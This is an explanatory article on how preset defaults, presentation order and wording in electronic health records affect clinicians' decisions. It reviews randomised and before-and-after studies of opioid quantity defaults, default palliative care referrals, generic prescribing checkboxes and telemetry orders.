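# How defaults, presentation order and wording affect the decisions of physicians and other experts

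## What defaults, order and framing are, and how to tell whether they sway an expert

Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including which one is preselected, which comes first and which are grouped together. Researchers study whether changing the layout changes decisions when the options stay the same. For professionals, the usual answer has been no. *Details Matter*, a BMJ article on attempts to influence clinicians, describes a traditional assumption that clinicians act purely from rational self-interest. A physician who did so would prescribe the same amount however the options were laid out on the screen.

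For example, a physician in an emergency department examines a broken wrist and decides to send the patient home with an opioid painkiller. She opens the order in the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians read patient data and order drugs, tests and treatments. The quantity box already contains 20, so the prescription will be for 20 tablets unless she changes the number.

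That 20 is a default, the option or value that takes effect unless the decision-maker changes it. If the box were empty, she would have to enter something herself, and a design like that, with no default, is called an active choice. The box is often part of an order set, a prepared list of orders for a common situation such as discharge after surgery. Some of those orders may be ticked in advance.

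Suppose she first picks the drug from a menu. If physicians pick a drug more often when it is listed at the top than when it is listed fourth, that is an order effect, a change in judgment caused by the sequence of the same information or options. Primacy means that what comes first has the greater influence, and recency means that what comes last does. A note under the menu might give the share of patients who need no refill, nine in ten, or the equivalent share who need one, one in ten. If physicians prescribe differently depending on the wording, that is a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words.

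Until January 2014, an academic emergency department with about 58,000 visits a year prefilled the quantity box on prescriptions with 20 tablets. It then left the box blank without notifying its prescribers. In *By Default*, Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018) compared the prescriptions before and after the change. The share written for exactly 20 tablets fell from half to 23%. Most of the shift was to smaller prescriptions. Those for fewer than 20 tablets rose from 43% to 68% of the total, and those for more than 20 rose from 7% to 9%.

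A fall from 50% to 23% is a fall of 27 percentage points. It is also a fall of 54%, because 27 is 54% of 50. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds twice as large, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

### The test, and why it needs two groups

To test whether presentation sways an expert, researchers present the same case in two ways that a careful judge should treat the same. If the answers differ, the presentation affected them.

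Researchers usually divide many physicians into groups at random, show each group one version and compare the groups. Ideally the same physician would answer both versions, but one who has just prescribed 20 tablets for a broken wrist will recognise the case the second time and may repeat the 20 from memory or to look consistent. Random assignment spreads all other influences (experience, opinions, the mix of patients) evenly between the groups, apart from chance, so a difference too large for chance can only be due to the presentation. In working hospitals, researchers may randomise whole clinics, as in the opioid trial *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*.

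The blank box illustrates the problem with evidence gathered without random assignment. Over the same months, the department's physicians also wrote fewer opioid prescriptions, down from 152 to 107 per 1,000 adults discharged. Santistevan and colleagues doubt that an unannounced blank box caused this drop, and mention growing public attention to opioids. Whatever did cause it could also have reduced the number of tablets per prescription. Such weaker evidence is common because hospitals change their screens often and, as Harrison and Patel (2020) observe in *Designing Nudges for Success in Health Care*, in most cases nobody first compares the new design with a control.

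Even in a perfect trial, if one group prescribes 20 tablets for a wrist injury and the other prescribes 12 for the same injury, the difference shows that physicians as a group are inconsistent, but not how many tablets the patient needed. Santistevan and colleagues faced this problem. After the default changed, their physicians prescribed a wider range of quantities, which may mean that they were matching the quantity to the pain or that each had fallen back on a habitual number. Deciding between these explanations requires separate evidence, such as a count of the tablets that patients swallow. A null result can also mislead, because a default may raise some physicians' quantities and lower others', leaving the average unchanged.

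It is easy to accept that two wordings of the same fact should make no difference to a physician's decision, but whether this holds for a default is open to dispute. Somebody at the hospital chose the default number, and the physician may learn something from it. Whether it is a mistake to follow the default therefore depends partly on why she follows it.

### Four explanations of a default's pull

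Defaults have a large effect on average, but the effect varies widely. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 observations, on consumer, environmental and health choices. In yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points (reported as "27.24%"). Ten of the 58 results showed no clear effect, and two showed the opposite effect. A single cause is unlikely to explain that much variation.

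A default may sway physicians because keeping it **saves effort**. Leaving the 20 alone takes no work, while changing it takes a click, some typing and a moment's thought. If this is the cause, the pull should grow with the work of changing the value and with the physician's hurry, and physicians who do overwrite the 20 should type the number they would have typed into an empty box. A surgical resident (a physician in specialist training) told Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, that the team moves quickly between cases and is "not gonna override things". The statistical support is weaker. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how hard it was to switch away from the default in each study, and the harder cases showed no larger effects. They warn against relying on this result because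 the scores were rough and effort varied little between the studies. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* counted keystrokes directly. A new default reduced typing at both of its sites. Prescribing clearly improved at the site where few prescriptions had previously followed the guidelines, but stayed much the same at the other.

The physician may read the default of 20 as advice, taking it as the hospital's view of a normal amount. If so, its influence should depend on who she thinks chose the number, and should weaken when she knows more than they do. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving which indicate that people infer policymakers' attitudes from the default. In Chua and colleagues' interviews, one resident said of Epic, the hospital's EHR, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic."

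A physician who does think about the number may still start from the default of 20 tablets. If the wrist injury looks minor, she may come down to 15, when she might have entered 10 in an empty box. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of an initial value or opinion on a later estimate. If it occurs, physicians who change the default should still enter numbers closer to 20 than they otherwise would. Counting prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets cannot detect this. Researchers would have to vary the default and look at the quantities that physicians typed in themselves. Jachimowicz and colleagues use the term endowment for the related idea that people treat the preselected option as the present state of affairs and judge the alternatives as departures from it. Default effects were larger in the studies that their raters thought likely to create that impression, though the result was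 only borderline in one of their checks.

A physician may accept a default because she never notices the number. If so, she should accept a wrong default as readily as a right one, leaving the box empty should remove the effect, and she should be unable to report the influence. Chua and colleagues came close to testing the last prediction. A Michigan hospital had cut the default for young people going home after a tonsillectomy from 30 opioid doses to 12 without telling anyone. Of the 16 surgeons they interviewed a year later, none had noticed the change, although ten had written at least one 12-dose prescription, and several of those ten believed that the new setting had not affected what they prescribed. But surgeons could miss the change and still notice the number. Some may have read the 12, thought it sensible and signed, and some of the residents may never have worked with the old order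 set. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, an interview study, gives some support to the stronger claim that clinicians overlook the content of an order. The hospital pharmacists and physicians interviewed were aware of errors that arose when a prescriber accepted an incorrect default order.

An experiment with playing cards suggests that these causes work together. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, asked people to judge whether a set of nine cards held more red or more black. Another participant, who had separate evidence, chose the default answer. People accepted the default 90% of the time when the two had the same financial interest, 74% when their interests were partly shared, and 58% when their interests conflicted. We would expect this decline if people treat defaults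 as advice. But Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025), in *Communicating through Defaults*, found that people follow a default more readily than they accept equally informative advice, so something besides the information must also influence them.

### When following the default is reasonable

The card game also gives a way to work out when a careful judge should go along. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the outset. The person who sets the default has evidence that points to the right answer with probability *q*, the decision-maker has independent evidence that does so with probability *x*, and the setter honestly presets the answer that she believes to be right. When the two disagree, the odds that the default is right are

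*q*(1 − *x*) to *x*(1 − *q*),

which favours the default exactly when *q* is larger than *x*. With *q* at 0.8 and *x* at 0.6 the odds are 8 to 3 for the default. Raise *x* to 0.9 and they become 9 to 4 against it. If the setter cares only for her own gain, the default may carry no information at all, and the decision-maker should go by her own evidence.

For the prescription screen, this depends on where the number came from. The Michigan hospital based its default of 12 on data about how many doses young tonsillectomy patients had taken, and chose it to cover most of them. A surgeon with no reason to think a patient unusual does well to accept it. A hospital in Memphis introduced a default of 20 tablets for its most common opioid to speed up prescribing, according to Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*.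 A physician who took that 20 for medical advice was mistaken.

### Should experts be harder to sway?

Experts may be harder to sway because they know more. In the 2013 card experiment, the best-informed participants almost always rejected a default that contradicted their own evidence, whoever had set it. Practice may also help, since a person who has made the same decision hundreds of times already has a preference. Opinions also become firmer over time, and Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that defaults affect people with strong preferences less. Harrison and Patel recommend defaults for cases where clinicians' preferences are weak. Philosophers call a general version of this argument the expertise defence, the claim that biases found in laypeople do not carry over to trained experts judging matters in their own field.

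The most direct evidence among these studies on whether defaults sway experts comes from a conference registration form. In 2008, environmental economists signing up for a meeting in Gothenburg had to answer whether they would pay 10 or 40 euros to offset the emissions of their flight. The form came with "yes" selected, "no" selected or neither, at random. *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option* (Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues, 2011) reports usable answers from 240 people. The shares who paid were 43% with "yes" preset, 39% with "no" preset and 47% with no default, differences that chance could easily produce.

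The contrast with the 27-point average is real, but it does not prove that expertise protects people from the influence of defaults. With roughly 80 people in each group, the gap of 4 percentage points between the two defaults has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also had no comparison group of non-economists. Löfgren and colleagues compared their result with earlier studies of other choices, and people who care about the climate may already have made up their minds about offsets, whether or not they are experts. The economists were also deciding at leisure whether to spend a little money, which differs from judging a case at work.

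The opposing argument is strongest when experts are at work. One of the Michigan residents described days with 15 tonsillectomies and almost no time between them. Routine gives an expert practice, but it also lets her sign a familiar order without reading it. Hospital staff also have good reason to trust the system in general, since they could not get through a day if they checked every preset value. Accountability, often cited as a safeguard, may either weaken or strengthen a default's influence. A physician who must answer for a prescription has a motive to think about it, but *Decision Science Can Inform Clinical Trade-Offs Regarding Cardiotoxic Cancer Treatments* points out that departing from a default adds personal responsibility, which makes keeping the default safer for her.

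Experts tend to think that their juniors are more easily swayed than they are. One attending physician (a fully qualified specialist) in the Michigan interviews thought that defaults signal the proper dose to busy residents, "although not for me". The prescriptions from Memphis don't show such a clear divide. After the hospital replaced the default of 20 tablets with a blank box, attending physicians in emergency medicine prescribed 4.9 fewer tablets on average, and residents 5.1 fewer. In surgery, attendings prescribed 5.3 fewer, while the residents' prescriptions barely changed. Lord and colleagues suspect that the surgical residents were so used to the old default that they kept typing it in themselves. The study had only before-and-after data, from months when concern about opioids was rising.

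## Randomised trials of defaults in working hospital systems

Researchers can separate a default's effect from other changes over the same period, such as growing concern about opioids, by randomising which screens get a new default, or when they get it. They have done this for opioid quantities, palliative care referrals and imaging during radiotherapy.

### Two emergency departments in California

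Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, randomised periods of time instead of people. The trial ran in two emergency departments, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) medical centre and at Highland Hospital, a trauma centre in Oakland. Prescription screens normally defaulted to 20 tablets at UCSF and 12 at Highland. During five four-week blocks between November 2016 and July 2017, the researchers replaced these defaults with 5, 10, 15 or a blank box that the prescriber had to fill in. They chose each block's setting at random, separately for three common opioids. Nobody told the staff about the changes or the study.

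The analysis covers 4,320 prescriptions by 104 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. For each extra tablet in the default, they prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), according to Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020; EMR, or electronic medical record, is another name for the EHR).

At this rate, raising the default from 5 to 15 tablets adds 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 tablets to the average prescription. A direct comparison of the two settings found a difference of 1.8 tablets. The average prescription before the trial was 14.8 tablets, so tripling the default increased the size of a prescription by about an eighth.

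The slope would have been 1 if every prescriber had accepted the default number and 0 if they had all ignored it. Because the slope is an average, 0.19 could mean that about one prescription in five follows the default exactly and the rest are unaffected, or that every prescriber moves about a fifth of the way towards the default, as we would expect from anchoring.

The slope is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) gives a second estimate of only 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12), from a model that adjusted for several variables. At that rate, raising the default from 5 to 15 adds 0.8 of a tablet. The estimates may differ because the trial mixes random and non-random comparisons. The researchers recorded prescribing under the old defaults of 20 and 12, each used at only one hospital, in the eight weeks before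 the random blocks and the eight weeks after them. The table compares each setting with the old default of 20.

| Default | Tablets below the average under a default of 20 | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | Both hospitals, random blocks |
| 10 | 1.2 | Both hospitals, random blocks |
| 15 | 1.1 | Both hospitals, random blocks |
| Blank | 2.0 | Both hospitals, random blocks |
| 12 | 2.5 | Highland only, before and after the random blocks |

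In the direct comparison, prescribers ordered 1.4 fewer tablets when the default was 12 than when it was 10. A larger default seems unlikely to make people prescribe less. Differences between the hospitals are a simpler explanation, because the default of 12 was used only at Highland, while the default of 10 was used at both. Every comparison with the default of 20 has the same weakness, because it was used only at UCSF.

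Comparisons among 5, 10, 15 and the blank box are safer. Defaults of 10 and 15 led to almost the same average, while a default of 5 lowered it by almost two tablets. By subtraction, prescribers who had to fill in a blank box wrote for about 0.9 tablets fewer than with a default of 15 and about 0.9 more than with a default of 5. We would expect this if the 15 pulled quantities up and the 5 pulled them down, but the blank-box figure has a margin of error of more than a tablet either way, so these two differences may be due to chance.

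The trial was also smaller than the number of prescriptions suggests, because only the settings for each block were randomised. Hydrocodone combined with acetaminophen accounted for 79% of the prescriptions, but with two departments and five blocks, its setting was randomly assigned at most ten times. An unusual month could therefore have distorted the average for a setting.

George (2020) points out in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* that Montoy and colleagues did not track whether patients' pain went undertreated or patients came back for more help. The researchers also did not examine whether the default affected who received an opioid at all.

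### Thirty-six sites in the Bronx

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a larger and longer trial. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomised 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. At half of the 36 sites, new prescriptions for common short-acting opioids defaulted to 10 tablets, which the researchers judged to be enough for three to five days. The other sites kept their existing screens, where the number was typically 30 or blank. The analysis covered the six months before the change and the 18 months after it, and included 490 prescribers and 21,331 adults without cancer who had received no opioid prescription in the previous six months.

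Random assignment left the two groups of emergency departments unequal, as can easily happen with so few units. The four departments differed so much in size that the researchers compared the largest with the other three combined, and a single random draw decided which group received the new default. Before the change, 38% of prescriptions at the intervention sites were already for 10 tablets or fewer, compared with 28% at the control sites. Comparing the groups only after the change would therefore have overstated the default's effect.

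Bachhuber and colleagues estimated the effect of the default by subtracting the change at the control sites from the change at the intervention sites, a method called difference-in-differences.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tablets or fewer, new default | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| 10 tablets or fewer, usual screens | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |
| Mean tablets, new default | 32.2 | 25.3 | −6.9 |
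| Mean tablets, usual screens | 45.1 | 34.7 | −10.4 |

The share of small prescriptions rose by 15.8 percentage points at the intervention sites and by 7.6 points at the control sites, a difference of 8.2 points. After adjustment for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, the estimated effect was 7.6 points, with an interval from 6.1 to 9.2. (This matches the change at the control sites only by coincidence.) So the default of 10 turned about one prescription in 13 into a small one. A before-and-after study of the intervention sites alone would have put the effect at 15.8 points, about twice the adjusted estimate.

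Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the new default, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe this directly, so Bachhuber and colleagues checked whether the groups' trends had been parallel during the six months before the change. They found no evidence that the trends differed, although six months is a short time in which to detect a divergence.

The result for the number of tablets is much weaker. After adjustment, the default reduced the average prescription by an estimated 2.1 tablets (0.9 to 3.3). In the raw data, however, the average fell by 6.9 tablets at the sites with the lower default and by 10.4 at the control sites. Taken at face value, that difference of 3.5 tablets would mean the lower default increased prescribing.

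Part of this reversal comes from the groups' different starting points. If both groups had cut their prescriptions by 22%, the control sites would have dropped by 9.9 tablets and the intervention sites by 7.1, and comparing those drops would make the default look harmful even though it had no effect. The statistical model avoids this problem by using proportional changes. But the raw proportional changes do not favour the default either, since the average fell by 23% at the control sites and 21% at the intervention sites. The estimated reduction of 2.1 tablets therefore depends on the model's adjustments.

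The mean is also a poor summary of these prescriptions, because a few very large ones can change it a lot. Before the change, the two groups had means of 32 and 45 tablets, but both had a median of 15. The median then fell to 10 at the intervention sites and 12 at the control sites, which suggests that the default reduced prescription sizes. I put most weight on the share of small prescriptions, because the raw and adjusted results agree on it and a very large prescription affects it no more than any other.

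The effect lasted between six and 18 months after the change, when the share of small prescriptions at the intervention sites rose by another 2.0 points relative to the control sites. Patients did not clearly make up for smaller prescriptions by coming back for more. About 12% in each group received another opioid prescription within 30 days, and the adjusted difference of 0.5 points could easily be due to chance. Over those 30 days, the intervention patients received an estimated 2.7 fewer tablets in total, but the fall in total dose was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Visits to clinics, emergency departments and hospital wards showed no clear change, although the researchers had no data on prescriptions or visits outside Montefiore.

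The averages may not show a problem with stronger drugs. Bachhuber and colleagues compared the default's effect on Schedule II opioids, the more tightly controlled group that includes oxycodone, with its effect on weaker ones. The effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 points higher for the stronger drugs, and the effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. These are differences between two effects, so repeat prescriptions of Schedule II drugs did not necessarily rise by 4.8 points. The comparison was exploratory, but the researchers suspect that some patients given the stronger drugs came back because 10 tablets had not controlled their pain. They suggest testing different defaults for different classes of opioid.

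### REDUCE, a trial that dropped its default

Another large trial, REDUCE (the first E and the D stand for "EHR Defaults"), was meant to test opioid defaults. Social Work Today's *Default Setting in EMRs 'Nudged' ED Physicians to Limit Opioid Prescriptions* described a plan to study a default, together with monthly reports comparing physicians with their peers, at 50 emergency departments and urgent care centres.

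The trial that took place tested feedback by email and did not include a default. Under its June 2019 protocol, published with *The effect of clinician feedback interventions on opioid prescribing* (Navathe, Liao and colleagues, 2022), each site was assigned to one of four conditions. Clinicians received monthly emails about their own large prescriptions, emails comparing them with colleagues, both kinds of email, or neither.

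Across 48 sites and 438 clinicians, Navathe and colleagues found that peer comparison cut the average prescription by 0.8 pills. Feedback on a clinician's own large prescriptions had no clear effect by itself, but the two kinds of feedback together cut the average by 1.2 pills. The estimated effects of defaults are somewhat larger, at 1.8 tablets between default settings of 5 and 15 in California and 2.1 tablets in the Bronx, and a default needs no monthly emails. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and their usual quantities differed.

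### Palliative care unless someone cancels it

A physician may accept a default of 10 tablets without much thought because the difference in quantity is small. Referring a patient to palliative care is a more serious decision. Palliative care specialists relieve the symptoms of seriously ill patients and help them decide how much treatment they want, and a referral may lead to a conversation about dying.

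Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024), in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, tested a default order for palliative care consultations at 11 US hospitals. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Under the default, the system ordered the consultation and the clinician could cancel it, whereas under usual care a clinician had to order it.

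The trials used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and the hospitals switch to the new system at different times, in random order. Researchers can then compare each hospital with its own past, and use the hospitals that have yet to switch to see what was changing anyway. They need the second comparison because more hospitals use the new system later in the trial, when other practices may have changed too.

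The main analysis included 24,065 patients who stayed in hospital for at least 72 hours. Specialists saw 43.9% of patients under the default and 16.6% under usual care, so the share was 2.6 times as high. They also saw patients about a day earlier on average under the default. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.17, but this compares the odds of a consultation, not the share of patients who had one.

The increase of 27 percentage points matches the average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices, mostly made by people with no special training. The match is partly coincidence, because Courtright and colleagues counted completed consultations and not just orders. Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*, so most of the patients who did not get a consultation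 still had an order for one. The trial did not require hospitals to hire more palliative care staff, and a shortage of specialists may explain the gap between orders and consultations.

Patients' outcomes changed much less than the orders did. The main outcome was length of stay, with deaths counted as the longest stays, and the median was 0.5% shorter under the default (confidence interval 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer). Deaths in hospital were similar, at 4.7% under the default and 4.2% under usual care. The odds of leaving with a do-not-resuscitate order were 40% higher under the default, and the odds of going on to hospice care were 30% higher. Whether these increases are an improvement depends on what the patients wanted, which none of these outcomes measures.

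A secondary analysis was more favourable. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default* reports that the median stay was 9.6% shorter among patients who had a consultation only because of the default. This estimate relies on assumptions, because nobody knows which patients would have had a consultation anyway. If the default added consultations for 27% of patients and shortened their stays by 9.6%, stays overall should have fallen by roughly 2.6%. The main result of 0.5% is much smaller, although its margin of error includes 2.6%.

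Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a similar default at 15 outpatient cancer clinics in Tennessee. Each Sunday an algorithm scored patients with advanced lung or digestive cancers who had appointments in the coming week, using risk factors adapted from national guidelines. At seven clinics chosen at random, the clinician received a message explaining why the patient qualified for palliative care. The clinician had 48 hours to opt out and had to give a reason for doing so. If the clinician did not opt out, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered a visit.

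Within 12 weeks, 130 of 296 patients at these clinics (43.9%) had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 22 of 266 (8.3%) at the other eight. For two years before the trial, clinicians in both groups had received reports comparing their referral rates with their colleagues', so the 8.3% already reflected any effect of that feedback.

However, the intervention changed more than the default. The nurse took over raising the subject with the patient and arranging the visit, and the request for a reason made opting out more awkward. Parikh and colleagues tested these changes together, so their trial did not measure how much a preselected referral would achieve without the telephone call.

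Here too, the effect on patients was less clear than the effect on referrals. Quality of life did not clearly differ between the groups after 24 weeks, when only 78 patients answered the follow-up questions, and survival was the same. Among those who died, 6 of 92 at the intervention clinics had received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 at the control clinics. That would be a worthwhile reduction in burdensome treatment, but only 20 patients across both groups had received these drugs.

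### Less imaging during palliative radiotherapy

Hospitals can also use a default to discourage care. Before each session of radiotherapy, staff may take an X-ray or CT scan to position the patient accurately. According to guidelines, daily scans are unnecessary when the treatment aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure, and they can prolong sessions for patients in distress. In a trial by Sharma and colleagues, described by The Hospitalist, 21 radiation oncologists in five practices began to see a default order for no daily imaging, but could still choose another frequency.

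The oncologists ordered daily imaging in 68.2% of treatment courses before the change and 32.4% afterwards. The raw fall was 36 percentage points, but the adjusted estimate was only 18.8 points. Ingram (2019) gives the same raw rates, rounded, but the adjusted odds ratio is 0.37 in one report and 0.43 in the other.

The gap between 36 and 18.8 points suggests that imaging was also falling for other reasons, and this design was not well suited to separating those from the effect of the default. The university practice switched first and the four community practices later. If those four switched together, random assignment could decide only which of two groups went first. The separate estimates for the university (22.3 points) and the community practices (27.5 points) are both larger than the combined estimate, possibly because when a whole group switches at once, nobody is left in it for comparison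 to detect a general decline.

The Hospitalist reports no outcomes for patients, so the case that they were no worse off without daily scans rests on the guidelines.

### Noticing a default, and resisting a bad one

The trials assigned defaults at random, so they are good evidence that the defaults changed what clinicians ordered, but they don't show whether the clinicians knew this. In California, a prescriber would almost certainly have noticed an empty box that she had to fill in, but she might well have missed that the default number had changed from 12 to 10. In Tennessee, each clinician received a message about each patient, but the nurse telephoned whether the clinician had left the message unread or had considered it and agreed.

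One way to find out would be to randomise the announcement as well as the default. Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, evaluated a cut in the default number of tablets that the department announced, but without a randomised comparison. Another way is to require clinicians to make a decision. BiotechHunter's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* lists a trial with 16,000 patients, due to finish in June 2026, in which an alert asks clinicians to provide palliative care themselves, call in a specialist or defer the decision. If consultations rise about as much as they did under Courtright and colleagues' default, that default may have worked mostly by prompting clinicians to think about palliative care.

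We can learn even less from the trials about bad defaults, because the researchers chose settings they expected to be safe or beneficial. Montoy acknowledged to George that a low default might leave some patients with fewer pills than their doctor would otherwise have prescribed. He considered the risk small because prescribers could always change the number, but that is reassuring only if they do so when the number is wrong for the patient.

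The Schedule II results from the Bronx give some reason to doubt that prescribers raised the default of 10 whenever a patient needed more, because repeat prescriptions and emergency visits shifted against the patients on stronger drugs. The opt-outs in Tennessee are harder to interpret. Clinicians stopped the referral for 31 of 296 patients, most often because they thought the symptoms were too mild, yet the recorded characteristics of these patients did not differ meaningfully from those of the others. The clinicians may have known things that were not recorded, or they may have opted out somewhat haphazardly. To test resistance to defaults directly, researchers would have to preset an order they believed was wrong for a real patient and count how many clinicians corrected it.

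## Before-and-after studies of redesigned order screens, and the reviews that pool them

When a hospital redesigns an order screen, the whole staff usually gets the new version on the same day, and researchers compare the orders written before and after the change. These studies cover more kinds of decisions than the trials, and some report much larger effects.

### Two ways to favour generic drugs

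Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, tried two defaults meant to replace brand-name drugs with cheaper generic equivalents. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) describes the first. When internal medicine physicians searched for a brand-name drug, the EHR previously showed the brand-name versions followed by the generic ones. After the redesign, it showed only generics, and physicians had to click on another tab to see the brand names. Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points relative to that of family medicine physicians, the comparison group.

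Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, give separate figures for the three types of drug in that study. The increase was 10.5 points for beta blockers, 4.0 for statins and 2.1 for proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The increase for proton-pump inhibitors could easily be due to chance. The ranking of the three increases is also uncertain, because the comparison group had only 51 physicians, against 204 with the new list.

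In November 2014, Penn Medicine changed the default in every specialty by adding a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen. If the physician left the box empty, the patient got the generic version. The share of generic prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4%, as Last, Buttenheim and colleagues (2021) report in *Systematic review of clinician-directed nudges in healthcare contexts*.

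The checkbox is stronger because one extra click undoes the default in the first design. For example, a physician might type "Lipitor", the brand name of atorvastatin, because she is used to that name. The first design shows her only atorvastatin. She may pick it, or she may open the other tab, select Lipitor and sign, in which case the patient gets the brand.

With the checkbox, she can search for Lipitor, select it and sign, and the prescription will still go out for atorvastatin unless she also ticks the box. The first default affects her search, which she has to do anyway, while the second affects the finished order.

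The 98.4% therefore describes the drugs that physicians ended up prescribing, and they may have kept selecting brand names as often as before. Many had probably never cared which version the patient got. The share of brand-name prescriptions fell from 24.7% to 1.6%, so either very few physicians wanted the brand enough to tick a box for it, or some who did want it overlooked the box.

The two results are not strictly comparable, because the 5.4-point increase is relative to a comparison group, whereas the checkbox reached all specialties at once and left no physicians on the old screen. Still, a gradual trend is unlikely to explain the checkbox's 23-point jump. Penn Medicine's *Default Options to Increase Generic Prescribing Rates* reports that the rate had stayed around 75% and rose immediately after the change. The page also reports savings of over $32 million and an effect that persisted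 two and a half years later. It credits the jump to the redesigned list, but the published studies attribute it to the checkbox. *Details Matter* cites a similar default that raised generic prescribing from 40% to 96% in one month.

### Opioid defaults while prescribing was falling

Changes in opioid quantities are harder to interpret because prescribing was already declining. Santistevan and colleagues studied a Wisconsin emergency department that replaced its default of 20 tablets with a blank box. The median prescription fell from 20 tablets to 15, but 20 remained the most common quantity, so many physicians were evidently typing it in themselves.

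Santistevan and colleagues checked whether the patients or the staff had changed. Severity scores and admission rates were about the same in both periods, and one physician had joined the faculty of roughly 30 while two had left. They could not check whether physicians had become more reluctant to prescribe opioids.

Such general reluctance should have reduced prescriptions for 30 tablets as well as those for 20. But the share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets more than halved, while the share for more than 20 rose slightly. The default is therefore the more likely cause of the drop in 20-tablet prescriptions. Both the default and the reluctance may have lowered the median.

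Lord and colleagues (2026) studied a Memphis hospital that removed its default of 20 tablets in March 2018. They compared the four months before the change with the four months after it, and found that the average prescription fell by 15%, from 18.2 tablets to 15.4. Attitudes have less time to shift over such a short period, but it is also hard to tell whether quantities were already falling. The estimated reduction was 3.3 tablets after adjusting for changes in who was prescribing and for patients' sex and race, but this adjustment cannot remove a trend that affected everyone.

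The longest follow-up comes from seven hospitals in Connecticut, which cut their default opioid prescription after surgery from 30 pills to 12 in May 2017. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024) covers 191,379 procedures from then until the end of 2021. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets in 2017 to 21 in 2021. The share of patients who got a refill within 90 days stayed between 18.3% and 19.9%, which suggests that the smaller prescriptions did not leave many more patients with too few pills.

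Prescriptions kept shrinking, but these figures are weak evidence that the default was responsible. The data start in the month of the change, so the whole decline took place while the default stayed at 12. An earlier study by Chiu and colleagues, which included data from before the same change, found an immediate fall of about five tablets, about half the later decline of 11. The two studies covered different operations, but it would be odd for an unchanged setting to have more effect in later years than when the hospitals introduced it.

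The distribution of prescription sizes supports the same conclusion. If surgeons had only become more willing to accept the default of 12, both larger and smaller prescriptions should have become rarer. The share at the default did rise, from 14.2% to 23.8%, but the share below it almost doubled, from 17.8% to 34.6%. The lower default may have changed surgeons' idea of a normal amount, or they may have responded to the wider concern about opioids. The number of opioid prescriptions across Connecticut fell by 20% between 2017 and 2021, but that count cannot show how much of the 35% fall in average prescription size would have happened anyway.

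In 2021 the Connecticut surgeons often departed from the default, prescribing more than it for 61% of patients who already had an opioid prescription but for only 37% of the others. A similar pattern appears in *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain* (Slovis, Riggio and colleagues, 2021), a study of 78,246 prescriptions at Thomas Jefferson University's hospitals and clinics in Philadelphia. In August 2018 the EHR there began to require a duration for each opioid prescription, with a single quick button for three days and a default quantity of 10 tablets.

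The median prescription fell from 54 tablets to 42, still more than four times the default of 10. The median for codeine fell from 42 tablets to 20, but for morphine and hydromorphone, two stronger opioids, it stayed at 60. Prescribers evidently ignored the default when it was far below what they usually gave. The hospital made three changes at once, so the effect of the default quantity can't be separated from that of the other two, and the study had no comparison group.

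### Designs that can rule out a trend

A before-and-after study is much more convincing when a similar order whose default did not change serves as a control. In *Effect of default order set settings on telemetry ordering*, Rubins, Boxer and colleagues (2019) studied orders for telemetry, the continuous monitoring of a patient's heart rhythm, at an academic medical centre. One order set for newly admitted patients had telemetry ticked in advance until the hospital unticked it. Among patients admitted with that order set, the share with a telemetry order fell from 79.1% to 21.3%. Two other order sets kept their settings and served as controls, and telemetry orders placed through them did not clearly change.

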